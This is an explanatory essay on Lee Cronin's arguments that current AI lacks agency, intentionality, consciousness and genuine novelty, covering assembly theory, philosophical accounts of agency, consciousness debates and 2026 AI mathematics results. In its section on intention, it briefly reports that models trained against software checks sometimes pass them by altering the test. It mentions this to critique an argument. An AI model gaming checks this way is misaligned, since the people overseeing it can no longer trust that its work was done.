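# Lee Cronin's argument that current AI lacks agency, intentionality and consciousness

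## Who Lee Cronin is and what he has said about AI

Leroy "Lee" Cronin is a British chemist who holds the Regius Chair of Chemistry at the University of Glasgow. He studies how life could have arisen from nonliving matter. With the physicist Sara Walker of Arizona State University and others, he developed assembly theory, which measures how much selection it took to produce a set of objects. Since 2023 he has also argued in interviews, in a debate and on X that people misunderstand artificial intelligence. He considers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to be tools that have no goals or experience of their own and cannot produce anything truly new. He therefore dismisses the fear that AI will become a dangerous agent.

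Here, "agency" means the capacity to act on goals of one's own. Engineers often use the word more loosely, for any behaviour that steers towards a goal. A thermostat or a chess program has agency in that loose sense, though nobody supposes that it wants anything.

Cronin uses AI in his own chemistry research. His laboratory builds robots that carry out chemical syntheses from written code, and he founded the company Chemify to develop that work commercially. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Lee Cronin*, an interview from December 2023, he described a machine-learning system that his team had trained on the electron densities of molecules, the clouds of charge around their atoms. A chemist gives the system a pocket in a protein. Starting from random noise, the system generates a cloud that sticks to the pocket without overlapping it. Another model, similar to ChatGPT, translates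 the cloud into a string of letters that stands for a molecule, and a robot then makes the molecule. The training set stopped at molecules with nine heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), yet the system generated good-looking molecules with twelve. Cronin called this a proof of principle and admitted that things kind of break. He also said that the molecules were new to his team, but he doubted that they were novel in his strict sense of the word.

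### How a language model comes to produce text

A large language model begins as billions of numbers, called parameters, with random values. Developers feed it an enormous body of writing, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point the model calculates how likely every possible next token is. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text.

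Further training turns this text-continuing program into an assistant. People write sample answers and rank the program's outputs, and developers adjust the parameters towards the answers that people prefer. Developers also set the program problems in mathematics or coding, let software check the results, and adjust the parameters towards whatever worked. When Cronin spoke to Fridman, he said that human beings were correcting the models all the time, which described the practice of 2023 fairly well. Training with software checks has grown a great deal since then. People are less directly involved in this method, because they choose the problems and write the checker but need not write the answers.

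A person uses the finished model by typing a prompt. The program generates a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers can also run the model in a loop where it sends commands to other software, reads the results and continues, sometimes for hours, without a new prompt. The industry loosely calls this set-up an agent.

### Assembly theory

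Cronin discusses AI in terms of causes, histories and selection, which he draws from his chemistry. *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, 2023), a *Nature* paper that Cronin and Walker co-wrote, sets out assembly theory's two basic quantities.

One is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from its basic parts when anything already built can be reused. For example, the word ABRACADABRA has an assembly index of 7 when built from single letters. The first three steps join A and B, add R, and add A to make ABRA. The next three add C, A and D one at a time to make ABRACAD, and the seventh attaches the ABRA already built. Without reuse, the eleven letters would need ten joins, so the lower index reflects the repetition inside the word.

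The other quantity is the copy number, which is how many identical examples of the object there are. A single intricate object might have formed by chance, but thousands of identical ones point to a process that reliably makes them. In the Fridman interview, Cronin gave the example of Teslas, which do not appear spontaneously, so anyone who finds many of them can infer that a factory exists somewhere. He added that he meant a physical process, in a cell or a factory, that constrains what gets made, not a mysterious memory in the universe.

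Sharma and colleagues combine the two quantities in one equation:

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a_i}\left(\frac{n_i-1}{N_T}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the assembly of a whole collection, which the paper defines as the total amount of selection necessary to produce it. The sum runs over the $N$ different kinds of object in the collection. For each kind $i$, $a_i$ is the assembly index and $n_i$ is the copy number. $N_T$ is the total number of objects, and $e$ is Euler's number, about 2.718. A kind of object with only one copy contributes nothing, because $n_i-1$ is then zero. A collection consisting only of a hundred copies of ABRACADABRA would have an assembly of about 1,086, compared with about 2.7 for a hundred copies of AB.

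So far, the theory has mainly been used to search for signs of life. Chemists can estimate a molecule's assembly index by breaking it up in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs the fragments. In *The Physics of Causation*, Cronin and Walker (2026) report a limit of about 13 for molecules from non-living sources, whereas Taxol, a compound from the bark of the Pacific yew, needs 23 steps. They argue that the number of possible molecules grows too fast with each step for the available matter to produce many copies of each. If each step divides the expected number of copies by 13, a sample of 10<sup>20</sup> molecules still holds some 25,000 copies of each kind after thirteen steps, but fewer than 2,000 after fourteen, and the spectrometer needs about 10,000 copies to detect a molecule. Cronin and Walker chose the rate of branching to match the observed limit, so the calculation illustrates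 their reasoning but does not independently confirm it.

Researchers dispute whether the index is new. Hector Zenil and colleagues argue in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) that it is a form of data compression, which shortens a file by exploiting its repetitions, and that an older mathematical theory of information already covers it. Cronin rejects this, arguing that compression assumes access to the whole memory at once, while in assembly theory a part becomes available only after it has been built. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (September 2025) also presents assembly as a distinct, measurable kind of complexity.

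### What the theory leaves out

The outcome of that dispute matters little for AI, because neither side is measuring anything like a mind. The published theory has no term for agency, intention or consciousness; its equation counts joining steps and copies. Sharma and colleagues state that they do not model functional differences between objects, which selection might act on. They track only the fact that some objects are reused more than others. A 2024 commentary, *Assembly Theory: What It Does and What It Does Not Do*, similarly says that the theory makes no assumptions about what is being selected or how. Cronin's claims about AI are therefore his own extension of assembly theory and need their own arguments.

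The theory's threshold also doesn't support Cronin's argument about AI. Cronin and Walker predict that anything above it is either alive or the product of life. A bacterium is above it, and so, presumably, is a car. A language model would surely be above it too, since it exists in many exact copies and could only have come from a long history of human language and engineering. Nobody could tell from the index and copy number alone which of these things act for themselves and which are tools.

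The 2026 paper does mention agency. Cronin and Walker expect objects with deep causal histories to show properties associated with living and intelligent systems, including "potential for agential and open-ended behaviour". They give no equation for this potential and no way to measure it, but they don't restrict it to biological organisms, and their abstract lists agential, intelligent and technological forms together as derivatives of life. They cite Walker's 2023 essay "AI Is Life" for the emergence of technology from biology. Someone could accept all of assembly theory and still believe that a machine might one day have goals.

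Cronin connects assembly theory to his view of AI through the causal chain, the sequence of earlier events that produced an object or an action. Fridman offered him cellular automata as an example of complexity from almost nothing. These are grids of cells that a computer updates by a fixed rule, and very simple rules can produce intricate patterns. Cronin replied that the pattern was "just a number running", and when Fridman asked about copies, he traced them to the people who produce the rules, and through those people to selection. He treats language models the same way, assigning the intention behind an output to the person who wrote the prompt or the program. That assignment is a choice he makes, because assembly theory implies that there was a causal chain but has no rule for deciding where in the chain the intention lies.

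### His statements since 2023

The Fridman interview remains the fullest statement of Cronin's position. He said that "we don't have any intelligence yet", only powerful machine learning, and that he calls AI "autonomous informatics" to make people grumpy. He called it a category error to say that such systems make decisions, because the decisions come from human beings. He said that a model trained on prime numbers would not know what a prime is. He put the chance of doom from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work a person can do, at zero. He told Fridman that a dog is sentient but that chatbots built with present technology are not going to be. His main worries were fake data and fake users.

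He was less absolute about AGI than these remarks suggest. He first said that it was far away and that he had seen no evidence of it. Half an hour later he agreed that it would come: "It's a matter of when and what hardware." He thought present hardware was the wrong kind and hoped to learn more by building information-processing systems out of chemistry. So he criticizes today's machines and the people who expect them to grow into something else, but he does not hold that only humans can ever be intelligent.

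He also hedged a good deal. He described sentience as far from his comfort zone, and said he was making up his idea of novelty as he went along. On whether training across many fields might explain the leaps of human thought, he said "I may be completely wrong", in the same talk as his flat "zero". These caveats affect how much weight his bluntest lines can carry, but quotations of those lines tend to leave them out.

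The next long exchange was Doom Debates' *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira*, published on 30 October 2024. Shapira, the host, argued that superintelligent AI could drive humanity extinct, and Cronin defended his claims about the limits of what AI can do. They discussed assembly theory, including its use beyond molecules, for about 25 minutes before turning to P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Cronin discussed AI again on Robinson's Podcast in November 2025 and January 2026, and in an interview with Wes Roth and Dylan Curious, also in January 2026.

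In their 2026 paper, Cronin and Walker recast two of the ideas behind the 2023 interview as physics. Cronin had told Fridman that one can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike, because the mechanism is known, but not the chance of AGI, because no mechanism for it is known. Cronin and Walker turn this into a general rule that it is not meaningful to assign a likelihood where there is "no mechanism for the object in question to exist". Their example is ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, which are possible anywhere in the universe but, as far as anyone knows, probable only on Earth, where cells make them.

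The other idea is that the future is open. In 2023 Cronin defined novelty as a new configuration that the past does not predict. In 2026 he and Walker argued that no single closed algorithm can predict which new objects will arise and persist, even though a computer can simulate any finite stretch of history afterwards. They also proposed a mechanism in which an outcome becomes a definite new kind of object only if it lasts long enough to recur. Cronin had given Fridman a looser account in 2023, suggesting that novelty arises when separate causal chains overlap, and that the more the histories of two objects differ, the more novelty their meeting generates.

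The equation has also changed slightly. The newer version multiplies the sum by a constant and counts every copy of a repeated object, whereas the older one subtracted the first. The paper's argument does not involve language models. When Cronin infers the limits of a chatbot from the paper's idea of an open future, he still does so in conversation.

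## Does an AI system have intentions or experience of its own? The prompter and the chemical brain

Cronin's argument about intention begins with the person who types the prompt. Late in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he said that machine learning was very good and would only get better, and then asked why anyone would think that a model was reasoning. His reasons, scattered over several remarks, form a short argument:

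1. Reasoning requires intention, a purpose that starts and directs it.
2. A model runs only because someone built it, trained it and started it.
3. The intention behind its output therefore belongs to those people.
4. So the model neither reasons nor decides, and to speak of its "decision-making ability" is a category error, the mistake of giving something a property that things of its kind cannot have.

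Cronin worded the third step as "if the model isn't reasoning, the intentions come from the prompter". Taken literally, that is circular, because it assumes that the model isn't reasoning, which is what he was trying to show. The argument works better if it depends mainly on the second step, which he relied on when Fridman objected.

Fridman suggested that a person could prompt a model to have an intention. ChatGPT spoke only when somebody spoke to it, but he saw no reason why a developer couldn't start it talking and let it continue. Cronin answered that the initial conditions still "came from someone starting it", so the intention came from outside. His answer applies equally to the ChatGPT of 2023 and to the models that developers now leave running for hours, and it would apply to a machine that had run unattended for a century. This means that advances in engineering don't weaken the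 argument, but also that nothing a machine did could count as evidence against it.

A person can start a process without intending everything that happens in it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, describe an example from chemistry, Cronin's field. Coscientist is a language model that other researchers connected to a web search and to laboratory equipment. They told it to perform a Suzuki reaction, a standard way of joining two carbon fragments, with the reagents available. The system wrote its own search query for the best conditions and later carried out the reaction in a real laboratory. The researchers wanted the reaction, but none of them had that query in mind. Cronin could fairly reply that the query had a purpose only because it served theirs.

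That reply doesn't cover every case. Models trained against software checks sometimes learn to pass the check without doing the task, for instance by altering the test. Neither the prompter nor the programmer wanted that. Perhaps the model didn't intend it either, and was pursuing a goal only in the loose engineering sense. But then step three is too simple, because people don't intend everything a model does.

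### Why a person's intentions count as their own

People have outside causes too. Genes and upbringing shape what a child wants, and a teacher who sets an essay starts the process that leads to a pupil's argument. If intention always belongs to whoever came earlier in the causal chain, the pupil's belongs to the teacher, the teacher's to her parents, and so on back to a time before there were any minds. Cronin needs a reason to credit the pupil with intention that doesn't also apply to the machine. The interview contains four possible reasons: evolution, embodiment, survival and free will.

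Cronin said that evolution produced the only general intelligences in the universe. He also put the probability of a Boltzmann brain, a conscious brain that forms by chance in a universe that lasts long enough, at zero. He objected that the idea leaves out the causal chain needed to produce a brain. That is a reasonable argument against minds with no history, but a language model has a long history, which includes the evolution of the people who wrote its training text. The argument excludes language models only if selection must produce a mind directly and cannot do so through engineers, which Cronin assumes without showing.

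Part of Cronin's case for embodiment is that the only embodied intelligence he knows of runs on the chemistry of human brains. He added that a brain runs on 20 watts while the computers behind ChatGPT need thousands. This is an argument about efficiency, and an inefficient machine could still have purposes. He brought up survival only to explain why people are good at producing new things, a skill they need because their surroundings keep surprising them. He did not connect survival with intention, although it may be the most promising of the four.

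Cronin argued at length only for the open future, which he thinks free will requires. He took the argument from the physicist Nicolas Gisin and warned that he would butcher it. To predict a collision perfectly, you would need to know the objects' positions to infinitely many decimal places. A golf ball contains a finite number of atoms, so it cannot store an infinitely long number. Cronin concluded that the present never fixes the future exactly, and that it is not yet true or false that it will snow in New York next week. A critic could ask why a ball has to store its position to have one, and Fridman began to press him on this.

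Even if the future is open, free will does not follow. Cronin recalled the AI researcher Joscha Bach telling him that randomness would only make a person behave randomly. Cronin accepted this "at that level" and suggested "constrained opportunity" instead. With Fridman, he reasoned in the opposite direction, using free will as a premise. He asked whether Fridman believed in his own free will, and when Fridman said yes, Cronin inferred that the future must be open.

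The golf-ball argument also applies to every finite object, including computers. Chip designers work hard to suppress small physical variations, but a developer can easily feed a model random numbers from a physical source. The model's output would then be as open as next week's weather, and nobody would say that the model had gained free will. Cronin also said that "we have no understanding of how humans make decisions". If that is true, it is hard to see how he can be sure that machines don't make them.

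### Two academic tests of agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a better answer to the regress in *Transforming Agency*, later updated to cover the commercial AI agents of 2025. They agree with Cronin that language models are not autonomous agents, but they set out the conditions a system must meet to be one. It must produce or at least sustain itself as something separate from its surroundings (individuality). Its need to keep itself going must make some things good or bad for it (normativity). And it must be the source of its interactions with the environment, in line with those needs (interactional asymmetry).

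Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It constantly rebuilds its own parts and membrane, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. It also moves under its own power. They contrast it with a hospital patient, who may get exactly what he needs but is not acting while the nurse does the work.

ChatGPT fails the first condition because people and equipment keep it in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say whether "ChatGPT" refers to the text being processed, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware underneath. ChatGPT fails the second condition because it does not risk falling apart if it acts badly, and because its developers chose the measure of error that training reduces. They think it partly meets the third. Alone, ChatGPT only responds to prompts, but in a loop with tools and stored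 notes it can rewrite the text that drives its next step. They compare it to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They write that language models never realize their mistakes unless someone prompts them to, but reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, now often correct themselves as they go. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the standard of correctness still came from training, so their condition still stands.

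A bacterium also comes from outside itself, from the division of another cell, but Barandiaran and Almendros hold that its goals are its own because of what it does now to stay in existence. A language model would fail this test even if it had appeared from nowhere, while a machine that truly maintained itself might pass even though an engineer had switched it on. Their account therefore supports Cronin's verdict on language models without relying on his point about who started them.

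Barandiaran and Almendros also offer a more careful version of the prompter argument. Intentionality, in philosophy, is the capacity of a thought or a sign to be about something. Philosophers distinguish the kind people have in their own right from the kind a road sign has only because people use it. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that a language model has the second kind, derived from its training text, in which a vast number of writers have left traces of their purposes. This explains why a model's answer can look purposeful in ways that the prompter never thought of. But they acknowledge that their conclusion depends heavily on the starting theory. If having a mind means drawing inferences from an internal picture of the world, as many founders of AI research assumed, they find it difficult to deny agency to systems like ChatGPT.

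Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil look for a definition of agency that covers people and the higher animals without requiring life or consciousness. They define an agent as a system that things can be up to. For example, it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on what it has learned and done, how it can act, and its surroundings, and its actions change all of these. They accept that every such system gets its first goals from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature", but an agent then forms new ones. A capuchin monkey that learns from its companions to crack food open with a stone, for instance, may go on to try the stone on any object it finds.

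This contradicts Cronin's third step, since everyone normally starts with goals from outside. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil still denied that the language models of 2024 were agents, because people prescribed what the models should learn and how. They thought that combining two existing designs, Coscientist and a simulated town, might change that. Each character in the town began with a paragraph of biography and then built up memories that shaped its plans. They argue that there is a case for calling the characters genuine agents inside the simulation, although the town's creators had said that they were not. The characters recalled the wrong events and made others up, so the design might not have worked outside the town.

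The two papers disagree even about the bacterium. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not count it as an agent, because it seems to react the way its kind does, not from anything it has learned as an individual. On their view, a language model with a lasting memory and the freedom to form new goals would come much closer to agency, while on Barandiaran and Almendros's view it would be hardly any closer, since it would still have nothing to lose.

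### The chemical brain

Cronin told Fridman that intention comes from outside, and in the same answer he conceded that AGI will come, on other hardware. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because somebody will have to build and start an AGI on any hardware. If an outside start deprives a machine of intention, the future AGI will have none either, and by the first step of Cronin's argument it will be unable to reason. If it can reason anyway, an outside start doesn't rule out reasoning in a language model, and any difference between the two has to come from the hardware.

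Cronin's interest in hardware comes from the order in which he thinks evolution produced intelligence. Life came first, then multicellular bodies, then movement, then senses. He then describes an animal that can see things coming towards it and can "remember the past and interrogate the present and imagine the future". Free will seems to come last. He said that what people imagine can change the future in ways that the known laws of physics do not predict, and he described freedom as a choice about what to build. He gave consciousness no step of its own, but it presumably belongs somewhere between memory and imagination.

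This is plausible as a rough history of animals, but it doesn't show that every mind has to develop the same way. Language evolved long after movement and the senses, yet language models acquired it without either. Cronin would say that the models have language but not intelligence. He may be right, but the order in which these abilities evolved can't establish that.

Cronin also thought that present hardware lacked the brain's connectivity and its ability to draw on every field at once. His example was a nephew who likes to be called Bill. When Cronin called him Billy, the boy answered, "All right, Leroy". He had worked out, without any training, that his uncle would dislike the longer name. Fridman expected future language models to manage that kind of joke. Today's chatbots do it easily, so a quick retort is no longer good evidence that a machine needs a different kind of hardware.

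Cronin's alternative is a project he called Chem Machina, after *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that may be conscious. He wants to engineer a gel that can work as reprogrammable hardware. He thought it could process much more information than current machines, train models billions of times more cheaply and combine knowledge from different fields. Fridman had introduced the chemical brain as a way to get conscious AI soon, but Cronin said he was "never going to make an intelligence" this way, because the gel would have no neurons and no glial cells, which support neurons.

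Success with the chemical brain would show that chemistry is an efficient medium for computing. It would not settle whether the gel had any purposes, since a chemist would still choose its tasks.

### Whether a machine could feel anything

Experience is separate from intention, since a machine might pursue goals of its own and feel nothing. When Fridman spoke of friendships with AI systems, Cronin compared a companion chatbot to a meditation tool and doubted that easing someone's loneliness made it sentient or entitled it to legal rights. Fridman said that people can also have a deep relationship with a dog, and Cronin replied that a dog, unlike the chatbot, is sentient.

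He gave no reason for trusting the dog over the chatbot, but there is a good one. The chatbot learned to write from people's descriptions of their feelings, so it might describe feelings at length whether or not it felt anything. A dog cannot describe its feelings, but it did not learn to whimper from such descriptions, and it has a nervous system, hormones and distant ancestors in common with its owner.

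Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes a similar distinction. In Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?* he says that a dog has an inner life of some kind and a table has none. He gives his reasons in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a January 2026 essay, where he argues that intelligence is mainly about doing things, whereas consciousness is about being, and that one can increase without the other. He points out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is built rather like a language model but doesn't talk, and nobody seems to think it is conscious.

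Seth argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. A computer program does the same thing on any suitable machine, but he argues that what brain cells do cannot be separated from what they are, because each neuron also has to keep itself alive. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism. An algorithm also stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, while a living thing has to resist decay continuously.

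Cronin would probably welcome Seth's emphasis on chemistry and time, but Seth grants that AI is arguably intelligent already and doubts only that it is conscious, while Cronin denies that it is either. If life is what matters, a wet computer would not be enough for Seth either, because a gel can compute without keeping itself alive. His journal article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* offers "reasons to doubt that AI is, or could be, conscious", rather than a proof that it cannot be.

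Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, believes that conscious machines already exist. Seth reports that Hinton has appealed to a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a silicon part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The person would surely stay conscious. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. Since consciousness never seems to disappear along the way, the argument goes, it cannot depend on living cells.

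Seth replies that a perfect silicon neuron is impossible, because it would need a silicon metabolism. Hinton's side could answer that brains tolerate noise and lose cells all the time, so an imperfect copy might be enough. But even a successful replacement would only show that a silicon copy of a human brain could be conscious. Hinton needs a further argument to extend that conclusion to language models, which are not such copies.

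Researchers are divided. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. By autumn 2026, AI companies were also addressing the question. Troy (2026), in *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, notes that Anthropic allows for the possibility of AI consciousness in the "constitution" it uses to train its Claude models.

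That October, Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi argued against the idea in a *Nature* article, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026). They distinguish intelligence from consciousness, challenge computational functionalism, and draw on theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. They conclude that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" and that researchers should treat it as not conscious by default. This is close to Cronin's view of chatbots, though more cautious than his flat denial.

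The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming objected in December. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) doubts both that AI is obviously not conscious and that it probably already is. He concentrates on the first of the three arguments, in which Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything an experiment could measure in a machine would count as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. That would settle the question by definition. Research on people has made progress by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and has linked consciousness to measurable functions such as metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) and agency. Fleming thinks scientists should test whether those functions need biology.

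Fleming's objection has little bearing on the other two arguments, and he agrees that fluent language misleads people about today's chatbots. But it also applies to the prompter argument, which rules out agency in a machine because of its origin, without examining what it does. Fleming adds that if some feature of living tissue turns out to be essential, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon. Cronin considers chemistry more promising, but he expects people to build an AGI on some kind of hardware, so he can hardly object to the attempt in principle.

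## Can a model trained on the past produce something new? The prime-number example

Cronin's claim about novelty is easier to test than his claims about intention and experience, because it concerns what a model produces. When Lex Fridman wondered on his podcast whether language models would ever come up with something truly novel, Cronin said he could show on the back of a piece of paper why that was impossible. He imagined training a model to identify prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves) on all the primes between zero and 1,000. He said the model would not know what a prime is. With a little cheating it might start to guess, he said, but it would never produce anything outside its dataset, because it only mines the past.

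There are 168 primes below 1,000, and the next one is 1009. Whether a model trained on those primes can identify 1009 depends on what it has learned. A lookup table recognizes only the primes on its list, so it misses all 135 primes between 1,000 and 2,000. A model that learns surface patterns may learn that every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If it classifies every number with one of those endings as prime, it identifies 1009, but about two in three of the numbers it accepts between 1,000 and 2,000 are not prime.

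A system that can write programs can do better by writing one that divides each number by the smaller primes. If 1009 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, about 31.8. The program therefore tries the eleven primes up to 31, finds that none divides 1009, and reports that 1009 is prime.

| Number | Factors | Lookup table | Last-digit pattern | Divisibility test |
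|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 7 × 11 × 13 | not prime | prime (wrong) | not prime |
| 1003 | 17 × 59 | not prime | prime (wrong) | not prime |
| 1007 | 19 × 53 | not prime | prime (wrong) | not prime |
| 1009 | none | not prime (wrong) | prime | prime |

The divisibility test works for every number. Cronin's list of 168 primes is enough to test every number up to 1,018,080, because any number in that range that isn't prime has a factor on the list.

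Fridman objected that he did not see why a system couldn't generate an algorithm that finds primes, or algorithms that generate further algorithms. Cronin began to answer that this too could be shown on paper, but moved on to the nature of reasoning without demonstrating it. His example works against lookup tables and crude pattern-matchers. To extend it to every model that learns from data, he would have to show that none can represent a rule and apply it to new cases, yet today's language models routinely write prime-testing programs.

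Cronin could fairly reply that the models got the rule from textbooks. The sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out the multiples of each one in turn, is more than two thousand years old. But this reply changes the claim. Cronin would be accepting that a model can use an old rule to go well beyond its examples, and disputing only whether it can find a new one.

### Inductivism and the chicken

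Cronin's deeper complaint is that AI systems are "just inductivists". Inductivism is the view that knowledge comes from generalizing over repeated observations. He illustrated the problem with a story he remembered from *The Fabric of Reality* by the physicist David Deutsch, in which a farmer feeds a chicken every day, and the chicken grows fat and happy and expects to be fed again, until one day the farmer wrings its neck.

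More data would not have helped the chicken, because a thousand days of feeding fit a kind farmer and a farmer fattening it for the table equally well. The chicken lacked the second explanation. The list of primes has the same weakness, since "is prime" and "is prime and below 1,000" both fit all 168 cases. A learner can prefer the simpler rule, and a few lines of code are simpler than a list of 168 numbers, but the list alone does not prove that the simpler rule is right.

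People have not observed the future either, and someone who knew about farming could have warned the chicken from past experience alone. Cronin's point must therefore be that people can invent explanations and AI systems cannot. He told Fridman that we can recognize new knowledge when someone proposes a theory, tests it, and sees that it is moving towards the truth. That description does not obviously exclude a machine.

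### Novelty and interpolation

Fridman suggested that language models already produce text that is new in a shallow sense, because it isn't in the training set. Cronin disagreed: "I think everything it produces comes from a training set." He distinguished novelty, which the past does not predict, from interpolation, which fills in or recombines what the training examples already contain. He argued that intelligence consists of leaps that nobody yet understands.

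Cronin attributed novelty to the meeting of different causal chains. He said the human brain can "mix it up a little" with stimulus from its environment. Once the result exists, it becomes common knowledge and no longer looks strange. This account fits awkwardly with his verdict on language models, because their training combines fields whose specialists seldom read each other's work. If novelty arises when different causal chains meet, these models should be a good place to look for it.

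An electron-density model from Cronin's own laboratory is another awkward case for his argument. By his account, it went from nine heavy atoms to twelve. He said its molecules were not really novel because they were constrained by the host, the larger molecule they had to fit inside.

Parrilla-Gutiérrez, Granda and colleagues (2024), in *Electron density-based GPT for optimization and suggestion of host–guest binders*, which Cronin co-wrote, are more modest about the size of the molecules. They trained the system on 133,885 molecules and say that it is unlikely to generate any with more than ten heavy atoms. Their main text does not mention twelve. They also present automatic synthesis by robot as a future aim, whereas Cronin described it to Fridman as part of the existing system.

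The paper is, however, more favourable to the machine on novelty than Cronin was. About 80% of the molecules in the team's benchmark samples were absent from the training set. For a doughnut-shaped host called CB[6], the system generated nine guests that chemists already knew to bind and seven that nobody had reported. All seven bound when the team tested them, including one of a type that chemists had reported could not form such a complex. An expert chemist still contributed a good deal by choosing which candidates to test, based on their resemblance to known guests, intuition, and whether a supplier sold them. Most of the tested molecules were therefore known substances that were new only as guests.

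Cronin's remark about the host doesn't settle much, because a human chemist designing a guest also has to fit it into the same cavity.

### Cronin's test for novelty

Cronin said he would change his mind if a person, a chatbot or anything else produced something truly novel that he could not predict "even having full audit trail from the past". To his credit, he applied the same standard to people and machines, but the test depends on what counts as predicting.

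It might mean calculating the output in advance. Anyone with a model's parameters, its prompt and the random numbers it used could in principle run it again and get the same answer, so on this reading no ordinary program could produce anything new. But Cronin does not always treat computation that way. When Fridman raised cellular automata, Cronin said that some are "mining novelty in the future by iteration", because nobody can tell what they will do without running them. If that is enough for novelty, a language model that works on a problem for hours meets the standard far too easily.

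It is more useful to call a result new if a well-informed person who had studied the record would not have expected it. This definition can't be applied exactly because, as Mossel (2026) points out in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the training data and the transcripts of people's interactions with the models remain opaque, which makes it very hard to tell reasoning from unattributed copying. The best substitute for the full record is the published literature together with what experts believed beforehand. Mathematics suits this approach well because mathematicians record their open problems and often say which answer they expect.

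### The mathematics of 2026

Cronin's view was once common among people who knew the technology. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi for *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that a year earlier people had thought a fundamental obstruction might keep language models from going beyond their training data. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof tested this with ten research-level questions that mathematicians chose because they were unlikely to be in the training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help.

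The clearest case for Cronin's test came in May. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An ordinary square grid gives about $2n$ pairs, since each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a more popular distance became the unit. For example, 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so a point well inside the grid has sixteen others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, which gives about $8n$ pairs. Taking larger grids and better distances, he reached

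$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The model replaced the grid with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had expected to matter here.

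People did little before the proof appeared. OpenAI's staff gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, and it generated this proof in one go. The staff then used the company's coding tool to improve the write-up, and nine outside mathematicians checked, simplified and extended the argument. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the nine also gave their separate opinions of how original the proof was.

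Most experts had believed the conjecture, so the existing record favored the wrong answer. Sawin explains that the method was easy to miss because the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix one richer number system and take more and more points from it, which recovers only Erdős's original bound, whichever system is used. The bound improves when the number systems themselves grow more complicated. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed to find one, warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

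Others saw less of a leap. Thomas Bloom was very surprised, but a little less so after learning that the construction extended Erdős's own. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right human experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time searching for it as they spent reading the proof, though she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also criticizes the model's paper for not properly citing closely related earlier ideas, and cautions that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

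Timothy Gowers suggests putting such judgements on a scale, based on the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take $k$ bits and the reconstruction then takes time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^k+t$, because someone without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. This improves on Cronin's yes-or-no test because the fewer hints a proof needs, the closer it is to the existing literature. For the disproof, Gowers's first hint would be "Look for a counterexample", and a later one would be to try number systems of increasing complexity. He guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, but admits he is speculating wildly. On that estimate, the disproof was a real but moderate step beyond the literature. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away in hindsight.

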